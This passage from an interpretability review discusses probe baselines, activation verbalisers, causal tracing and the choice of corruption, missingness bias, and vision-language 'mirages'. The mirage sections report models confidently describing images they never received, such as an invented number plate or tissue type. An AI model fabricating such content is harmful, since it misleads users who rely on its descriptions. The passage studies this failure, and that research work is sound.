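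- **Locations of places.** The researchers predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly and were clearly better than the random ones by the end.

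The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences may have been too small to confirm it. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech. The other layers may well contain the information, but much of it is already available from the words and remains after they pass through random layers.

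The location test used a different null model from the other two because it was designed to answer a different question. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result requires any training. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether it requires anything beyond them, and randomising a single block tests whether it depends on that block. The paper also proposes partially trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Rotations don't help with ordinary linear probes, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy. They are more useful for claims about individual neurons.

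Beating a random network is also fairly weak evidence that a probe has found a true representation, because training can make a spurious correlate easier to read too. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) used a fully random copy of Mistral-7B as its baseline for detecting the genre of a text. It incorrectly argued that if probes did better on the trained model, they must be relying on true representations instead of spurious correlations.

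### When a language model reads the activations

Activation verbalisation replaces the probe with a second language model, the verbaliser, which receives activations from a target model and describes them in words. The verbaliser has its own knowledge, so a correct answer may come from that knowledge, the target's activations, or both.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They used Llama3 and Ministral, each with about 8 billion parameters, and in the main experiment the target and the verbaliser started as the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations at all positions in a layer. Patchscopes needs no training and copies the activation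 at a single position into the verbaliser. The text-only baseline was the same model, given the target's input and the question as text, without any activations.

| Method | Llama3 | Ministral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained verbaliser (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over the six tasks. Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question and got credit if any of them was right. For Llama3, the trained verbaliser and the baseline tied on average but differed on individual tasks. The verbaliser was significantly better on both athlete tasks (0.66 against 0.59 for positions, and 0.84 against 0.76 for sports), while the baseline was better at naming the country a dish comes from (0.58 against 0.45). The averages therefore don't rule out that the activations helped on some tasks.

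The second experiment tested whether a verbaliser could succeed by reconstructing the input text. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover the text from layer 15 activations, then gave its reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama3. Llama3 scored between 0.42 and 0.82 on the six tasks, with an average of 0.64. When both methods used only layer 15, the trained verbaliser beat reconstruction on both athlete tasks, by 0.68 to 0.58 and 0.83 to 0.76, and tied with it on a third task. These results contradict the paper's claim that reconstruction always beats verbalisation under that condition. The experiment still shows that the activations preserve enough of the text to explain most of the verbaliser's success.

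In the third experiment, the researchers trained only the target on biographies of invented people, with invented attributes such as their country and favourite food. The verbalisers scored 0 on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that only the verbaliser had been trained on the biographies. If its answers had come only from information in the target, it should have scored 0 again. Instead, Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50 and the trained verbaliser between 0.12 and 0.45. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, but the verbaliser could produce them only because it had been trained on the biographies. This is the strongest of the three results because it shows verbalisers attributing information to a model that doesn't have it.

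The scores of 0 are harder to interpret. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations scored between 0.18 and 0.38 for people outside its training data. This is modest evidence that the activations contained facts that a verbaliser could miss. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what an activation contains from what a verbaliser can put into words, and reports fine-tuned verbalisers with blind spots for specific concepts.

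More recent work has tried to design tests that can't be solved from the input text alone. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluated its verbalisers on tasks where the answer doesn't appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran a real version of the secret-word example. It used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and gave all three the same text. The verbaliser, which had been trained only on the original model, gave three different answers. Reconstructing the text can't explain this, so the differences must have come from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason why verbalisers are hard to evaluate, and releases a set of tests, AObench, to help.

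### What a tie with the baseline means

Li and colleagues conclude from the text-only baseline that their factual questions can be answered without access to the target's activations. This doesn't show that the activations fail to represent the answers. The baseline was itself a copy of the target model, and if Llama3 can produce "yen" when given "Japan", something inside it must lead to that answer. The baseline's success is therefore evidence that the model stores the fact, even though the evaluation can't show whether the verbaliser got it from the activations.

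No probe can beat a sufficiently strong input-only baseline, however clear the representation is. A network computes its activations from its input, so another program with the same input and weights can compute them too. If an input-only baseline matches a probe, the evaluation cannot reveal a representation, though one may still exist. The same reasoning applies to text-only baselines for questions about images.

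A very weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is, because the probe gets credit for every feature of the input that the baseline misses. It makes sense to report several baselines of different strengths, and to choose test inputs on which the strongest ones fail. Li and colleagues suggest looking for questions that the target model and the verbaliser, the model that answers questions about the target's activations, would answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

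A rerouted condition can do the same for an ordinary probe. In the dog-or-cat network, the photo predicts the animal as well as site F does in the intact condition, so a probe on F can't beat the input-only baseline there. But a baseline trained only on runs with photos can't use captions, so when a caption replaces the photo, it gets at most 90%, from the context cue. The probe on F, also trained only on runs with photos, still gets 100%.

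## Altering the input: how the choice of corruption moves the answer

A probe can show that a concept is readable at a site, but not that the network relies on that site. Causal tracing tests for reliance by damaging the part of the input that carries the information and then restoring one internal state at a time. The result depends heavily on how the researcher damages the input. The best-known example of such a result is the claim that language models recall facts in their middle feed-forward layers.

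### Three kinds of run

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the intact prompt and stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
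3. In a restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but sets one activation back to its clean value. All later steps then proceed as usual. There is one such run for each layer and position.

The indirect effect of a site is

IE = P(answer after restoration) − P(answer in the corrupted run).

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoration. The indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.55, so restoring the site recovered 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%, of the drop.

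These percentages don't have to add up to 100% across sites. In the earlier example about Anna's trip, suppose the researcher adds noise to "Paris". Restoring the output of either the head that copies the city or the feed-forward layer that works out the country would fully recover the answer "French". So a large indirect effect at a site doesn't show whether that site is a route for the information or a representation of the concept.

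Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise was three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings, and it reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration worked well at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from the states there. It also worked well at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop.

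To see which components were responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of feed-forward or attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention layers recovered only 1.6.

The state at that token might still only have identified the Space Needle, leaving later layers to look up the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not cause a similar loss. This is fairly good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers add something the lower states lack. Meng and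 colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve stored properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

This pattern has exceptions. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced the 28-layer GPT-J and found that attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect, which was absent in GPT-2 XL. The paper suggests that GPT-J uses this attention to recognise names made of several tokens. A test that held attention at its corrupted values again suggested that attention was not important for recalling the fact.

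### Noise or another valid name

To check whether their choice of noise mattered, Meng and colleagues also tried extending it to the token after the subject, matching it to the distribution of real embeddings, and drawing it from a uniform distribution. The effects were often weaker, but the pattern stayed much the same. However, all of these variants produce embeddings that no real sentence would.

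Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for another valid one with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 such pairs with GPT-2 XL and restored a window of five feed-forward layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect of restoration had a clear peak around layer 16, but this peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

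This could be because the two corruptions remove different information. Suppose one site holds only the fact that the subject is a European landmark, while another holds which landmark it is. Noise removes both, so restoring the first site would make "Paris" more likely, along with other European cities. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum would leave the first site unchanged, because both are European landmarks, so restoring it would do nothing. Both results would be correct, because the first site holds useful information about the subject but not enough to single out the Eiffel Tower.

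Noise may also break the later steps that a restored site depends on. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". Earlier research had found a group of heads, called name movers, that copy a name to the output, and another group that largely determines which name they copy. On intact prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the second "Tom" was replaced with "Ann", they still favored the right name, which was now "Tom". When noise was added to the second "Tom" instead, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

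When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that guide the name movers, they recovered the entire gap under replacement, but only 49% of it under noise. Under noise, the name movers no longer respond normally to these heads, so a researcher who used only noise would underrate the heads.

Noise can give an effect the wrong sign. One head in the first layer helps the model detect that a name occurs twice, but under noise it appeared to make the right answer less likely. This head takes the noisy embeddings directly as input, and its usual attention to the first "Tom" had largely disappeared.

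Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, but they don't call the results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

### Other choices that move the peak

The result also depends on which words are corrupted. In the "Ann and Tom" sentences, corrupting the second "Tom" failed to reveal most of the three name movers, while corrupting "Ann" and the first "Tom" revealed all three with almost every technique.

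The choice of which words to corrupt also affects where a fact appears to be located. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) applied causal tracing to the words that state the relation, such as "is in downtown", instead of the subject. The decisive position was then the last relation word, which is also the final position in a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The most active feed-forward layers there were either early or in the middle-to-late range. The site at the last subject token is therefore better described as a place where the model handles information about the subject than as the location of the whole fact.

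The measure of success can change how much each token appears to matter. A researcher can measure the probability of "Paris", or the difference between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome". Under replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when they used probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the score difference. A researcher who uses probability may also miss components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero, restoring such a component can't lower it much further. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer the score difference.

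Restoring several layers together also makes a peak look sharper. When noise was used to corrupt the input, restoring a window of layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise get through. In either case, the effect comes from the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

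### Does the traced layer predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their finding to design ROME, which changes a fact by editing one feed-forward layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the layer had stored the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME at each of nine layers to replace the correct answer with a false one. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. They then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict.

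| Predictor | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edit layer was known, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit successfully.

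The 94.7% is less dramatic than it looks, because average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. That one layer probably accounted for much of the variation, and tracing had little left to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. The high success rates also undermine the original argument for ROME, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

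Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing. In separate tasks, they erased facts, strengthened them, replaced the answer with the model's output from the corrupted run, and trained the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The improvement was most consistent in the noisy-subject task, where the edited model received the same kind of input as in tracing. This suggests that a trace partly describes how the model recovers from a particular corruption.

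Hase and colleagues argue that tracing is about which states carry factual information as the model processes a prompt, while editing is about where a change would best alter the model's output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and it did correctly identify the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

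Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example that fits this defence. As GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", they converted its residual stream into word scores after each layer. Before any edit, a word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The edit changed the answer, but apparently not by changing the process that produced the original one.

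I find the defence convincing, but it means researchers can't use a successful edit to confirm a traced location, or use a trace to choose the best layer for an edit.

### A region, but not a layer

Benz and colleagues also traced several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The traced layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the layer from 18 to 14. These were case studies of a few prompts, and Benz and colleagues say that only a deeper investigation could settle the matter.

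The three peak layers for the Eiffel Tower, 12, 16 and 20, are more consistent than they seem. With the ten-layer windows that Meng and colleagues used, they would represent layers 8–17, 12–21 and 16–25, which overlap. Benz and colleagues also saw the results cluster in one region of the model. Still, a researcher who used a different wording could easily have named a different layer.

There was also some variation behind the original averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each fact, restoration raised the average probability of the right answer to 19.5%, higher than with any fixed layer. Picking the highest of many values always raises the average somewhat, so this difference need not come entirely from facts being in different layers.

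The region also appears in quite different models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two ordinary language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A masked diffusion model starts from blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in early-to-middle feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in the attention of the upper layers. Dream was built from Qwen's weights, so its agreement with Qwen is weaker evidence than the agreement of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch.

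Park and Jo used noise for all of these traces, but they also tested LLaDA and Dream with two methods that leave the input intact. One used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward output contributed to the answer. The other zeroed ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Both ranked the layers much as tracing did, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for both methods in Dream, so the noise probably did not create the early site.

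The strength of the effect varied much more. For answers with a clean probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the early site recovered 76% of the gap in LLaMA but 19% in LLaDA, and 66% in Qwen but 41% in Dream. Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The best layers for editing matched the trace closely in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) but not in Dream (0.33), where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them.

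### Hiding part of an image

To hide part of an image, a researcher usually has to replace that part with something, such as black or grey pixels or a blurred version of the original. The network may then react to the replacement. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

Researchers blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies images. Its answers drifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". A photo covered in black squares does look a bit like a crossword. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the answers were largely unrelated to its content.

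This bias affects any method that locates important parts of an image by hiding them. One such method, LIME, hides different combinations of regions and scores each region by its influence on the answer. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME scored highest with one colour matched those it scored highest with another hardly better than random regions would. Hiding the regions LIME picked also changed the answer about as fast as hiding random ones.

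With a vision transformer, a researcher can leave out some patches of an image without filling the gap. When Jain and colleagues did this, their model mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. But they had changed the network as well as the method of removal. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a vision transformer can still fail when patches are blacked out. Their model correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour was still visible.

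Both papers measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without hidden regions. If *q* is a class's share of predictions on intact images and *p* its share on altered ones, a common measure is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all classes. Suppose a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of intact scans but only 10% of altered ones. The bias is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

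This number doesn't show whether the additional "healthy" answers are mistakes, since they would be reasonable if the black patches covered the tumours. It also measures only the net change, so it would be zero if as many scans switched from "healthy" to "tumour" as the other way round.

Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in ResNet-50 by retraining it on images with half of the patches hidden, but this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its output. They replace the list of class scores *z* with *Wz* + *b*, and train *W* and *b* so that the answer for an altered image matches the model's answer for the intact one. This improved the explanations from LIME and a similar method on brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the output.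 But the correction doesn't help a researcher who wants to patch activations from a run with black patches, because it changes nothing inside the network and those activations are still a response to an unusual image.

Comparing two normal inputs is usually better for patching. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) studied how vision-language models judge whether a request is safe. Some of its pairs used the same image with two prompts that differed by one word, which made one prompt safe and the other unsafe. It patched states in both directions, at strengths from a quarter of the difference to full replacement. In other pairs, the prompt stayed the same and the image changed. Leaving out the image is a different kind of test, because the model may fill in the missing image.

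### Choosing a corruption

The corrupted input should remove the information about the concept and leave everything else as similar as possible, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Researchers therefore have to define the concept before they choose the corruption. In the prompt about Anna's trip, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes both the country and the city. If the state at a site also changes when "Lyon" replaces "Paris", which keeps the country the same, the site holds something other than the country, or something in addition to it.

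| Corruption | What it removes | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise on a name | Nearly everything about the subject | Later components may stop working normally |
| Another valid name | Only what differs between the two names | Sites with information common to both names show no effect |
| Black, grey or blurred patches | The visible content of a region | The network may treat the filling as content |
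| Leaving out patches | The region itself | Not every network can process the remaining image |
| Another real image | Whatever differs between the images | Several things may differ at once |

Another valid name or a closely matched image is a good default replacement. Noise is useful when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens. The corruption also has to be strong enough to measure indirect effects. Meng and colleagues found that weak noise left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Small gaps also make percentages unreliable. For example, if the probability is 0.06 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.08 after restoration, the site has "recovered" 300% of the gap. For this reason, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at similar levels of confidence.

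A single corruption can't show whether a result comes from the network or from the way the researcher damaged the input, so it makes sense to use at least two and to repeat the test with reworded prompts. The second corruption can target the same information in another way, such as by replacement if the first used noise, or target different information. In multiple-choice questions, for example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swapped either the symbol of the correct option or its content. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests patching unrelated states as a control. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests necessity.

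If two corruptions give different locations, the conclusion depends on how they differ:

- If noise shows an effect and replacement doesn't, try a replacement from another category, such as a company instead of a landmark. If the effect returns, the site probably holds information that the two landmarks had in common. If it doesn't, the noise may have disrupted the network.
- If replacement shows an effect and noise doesn't, check whether later components still behave normally under noise. If they don't, the result from replacement is more trustworthy.
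- If corrupting different words reveals different sites, both results may be correct. The claim should say which information each site carries.
- If rewording moves the peak by a few layers, claim only the range of layers, and test that range as a whole.
- If none of this explains the disagreement, report each result together with its corruption, and don't claim to have located the concept.

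## When the network represents something it was not given

Some tests leave out the input that carries a concept instead of damaging or replacing it. The network still computes a value at every site, and a researcher has to decide what that value means. Suppose a user asks a vision-language model which breed of dog is in a photo, but forgets to attach the photo. A site that normally varies with the breed could then be in one of three states:

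- It carries no signal, so its value tells later layers nothing about a dog.
- It signals that something is missing. Its value is distinctive because there is no photo, and later layers could use this to make the model ask for one.
- It signals a breed. It has the value that a photo of a labrador would produce, and the model answers "labrador". Site F in the dog-or-cat network behaved this way when it took its value from the context cue.

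A probe trained to tell labradors from poodles can't distinguish these states, because it always outputs one of the two breeds, whatever the activations are. Even an activation of zero is ambiguous, because many networks replace negative values with zero. The input may contain nothing that activates the neuron, or something in the input may be suppressing it.

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

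A neuron can be active because a concept is missing, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call an encoded absence. Suppose a neuron computes *z* = *a* − *b*, where *a* measures features of Irish setters and *b* measures features of Sussex spaniels. A picture of a setter gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *z* = 1. If the picture also contained a spaniel's snout, *b* would rise to 1 and *z* would fall to 0. The neuron's response to the original picture therefore depends partly on a snout that isn't there. In general, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in the context of an input *x* if

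*z*(*x* with the concept) < *z*(*x* without the concept).

This definition covers any concept that lowers the neuron's activation, whether or not later layers use the neuron to detect that the concept is missing, so it is closer to a definition of inhibition than of representation. The neuron in the example also wouldn't detect a missing photo, because *a* and *b* would both be 0, and so would *z*. The absence of a snout can affect its activation only if something else, such as the rest of the setter, activates it.

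Common explanation methods miss encoded absences. Attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to a neuron's activation, but a snout that isn't in the picture has no pixels to score. Feature visualisation searches for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which leave out anything that suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues adapt both methods. Non-target attribution computes the scores for "setter" on pictures of other classes, such as spaniels, where the snout is present and can receive a negative score. Minimising feature visualisation searches for the inputs that most reduce the neuron's value, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero.

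They first tried this on a small, hand-built network modelled on motion detectors in the fruit fly. One output subtracted right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The usual methods showed only the left-to-right motion, while the adapted ones also showed the right-to-left motion that suppressed the output. They then trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection to the other colours and a negative one to green. The usual methods highlighted the other colours, and only the adapted ones showed that green mattered.

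For networks trained on ordinary photographs, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron or channel and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
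| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Pasting a random patch into the corner had only a small effect. The least activating patches suppressed neurons far more strongly in the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, but only slightly more in the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues also tested patches from an older method that describes neurons with logical rules such as "water but not blue". These had no more effect than random patches, because the older method looks for concepts that don't overlap with a neuron's activity, and such concepts need not suppress the neuron.

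Some channels in ResNet-50 seemed to use the absence of features to separate similar classes. One channel that was important for recognising Border Collies responded least to features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The study's evidence for this is a few illustrated examples.

A network can also learn to use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch next to it. The network learned to rely on the patch. When they penalised attribution to the patch for the "benign" output, the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. A second penalty, based on non-target attribution, raised this to 43%.

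On photos without patches, the resulting network was 81% accurate, the same as one trained on unbiased data. But it classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch and only 43% with one, so much of the bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed it. Hiding parts of a patch-free photo could not have revealed this problem, because the researcher has to add a patch to see its effect.

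### Answers about images nobody sent

Vision-language models often answer questions about images they haven't received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues measured this in *Mirage* (2026) with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, all without images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

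The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The answers could be very specific. Asked about a photo that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number plate as "BYR 3342". Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The scoring was slightly broader than the definition of a mirage because it counted confident answers even if they described nothing visual.

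Models can also score well on visual benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

Some of this is luck, as a similar test in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) shows. Five models were given 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but with five models guessing at random, that figure would have been 70%. One of the five usually returned no answer, which lowered the observed figure. On open-ended questions other than yes/no questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, at least one model was right only 17.5% of the time.

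Luck can't explain all the correct answers that models give without seeing an image, however. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were comparable to those of models that had seen the X-rays. A correct answer or a convincing description of an image is therefore not evidence that a model has formed a picture internally.

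Asadi and colleagues found a hint that GPT-5.1 does more than guess when an image is missing. It did worse on all three benchmarks when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if it had an image. But the new instruction also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. They acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference and needs tests on the models' internal states.

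### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for such internal evidence in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. It examines whether a model that has an image sometimes answers as if it didn't, and whether the model's activations reveal this.

An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if it agreed with the no-image answer and used very similar words. They labelled it non-mirage if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They set aside cases where the model answered confidently both times but differently.

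They also reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. When the rewording changed the label, they kept one answer of each kind, so both answers had the same image and question content. These matched pairs should make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of feed-forward layers, whole attention layers and individual attention heads. One type of probe was logistic regression on the activations from the run with the image. Another, the difference probe, first subtracted the activations from the run without the image. Their input-only baseline was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and word pair in the model's answer. The table shows accuracy on all three benchmarks combined, with probes on the residual stream. Chance is about 50%.

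| Classifier | Ovis, matched pairs | Qwen, matched pairs | Ovis, all examples | Qwen, all examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 72.2% | 61.2% | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Difference probe | 91.8% | 77.4% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Naive Bayes on the answer's words | 64.9% | 52.2% | 75.7% | 72.8% |

The probes detected no signal in the vision encoder, which processes the image, or in the projection, which converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model.

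From these results and the differences between benchmarks, Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from patterns in the text or constructs false visual content in its internal activations and answers as if it had seen it. They suggest that the second kind dominates in VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. The probes were most accurate there, and the questions revealed little about the answers. For Ovis, the correct answer was even slightly less likely on average when the prompt included the question than when it only asked "What is the answer?"

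### Is there a false picture inside?

The evidence for false visual content is much weaker than the accuracy of the difference probe suggests, partly because of how answers are labeled. If a model says "no" when asked whether a healthy chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and also says "no" without the X-ray, its answer counts as mirage-like, even though the model may have examined the X-ray carefully. The label mostly records whether the model answered a particular wording of the question without an image.

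The probes also had access to the answer, because Ben-Levi and colleagues fed the complete conversation back into the model and averaged the activations over positions that included the model's own response. A probe could therefore pick up on the response's wording. Naive Bayes is a weak test of this, since it ignores word order and meaning, but it beat logistic regression on the larger dataset for both models. On the matched pairs, the probes did better than Naive Bayes by 7 to 9 points in the table. But there were only 164 examples for Ovis, and 18 of these came from MedXpertQA, one of the three benchmarks. On that benchmark, Naive Bayes scored 66.7% and a probe on Ovis's feed-forward outputs scored 63.3%, contrary to the paper's claim that the probes always did better.

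For attention, Ben-Levi and colleagues reported the best test accuracy among all heads and layers. The highest of so many scores will usually be above the true accuracy, so these results need a fresh test set.

The difference probe has a more serious problem. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code, the model answered with and without the image, and the code then processed both conversations, including the answers. If the original experiment worked the same way, the activations from the run without the image may encode whether the model refused to answer, which defines the non-mirage label. For mirage-like examples, the two answers are nearly identical by definition, so the difference in activations should be small. The probe could do well by detecting this, even if the model never forms a false picture. The Naive Bayes baseline received only the answer given with the image, so it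 couldn't use the same shortcut. With both answers, a simple search for refusals would get every label right.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a version that used the same answer text in both runs and averaged only over that text. It correctly ranked a valid image against a blank or wrong one in 93% of comparisons. The difference between the runs therefore contains information about the image itself. But this experiment used a different label, so it doesn't show that the original probe had found mirages.

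The probes could not have found a signal in the vision encoder for the matched pairs. The encoder and the projection process only the image, which is the same for both members of a pair, so the activations are also the same, whatever the label. This also applies to the image positions in the language model, because they come before the question and cannot draw on later positions. Any difference between the members must therefore be at the question or answer positions. False visual content could still form there, but the probes give no reason to think that the difference is visual.

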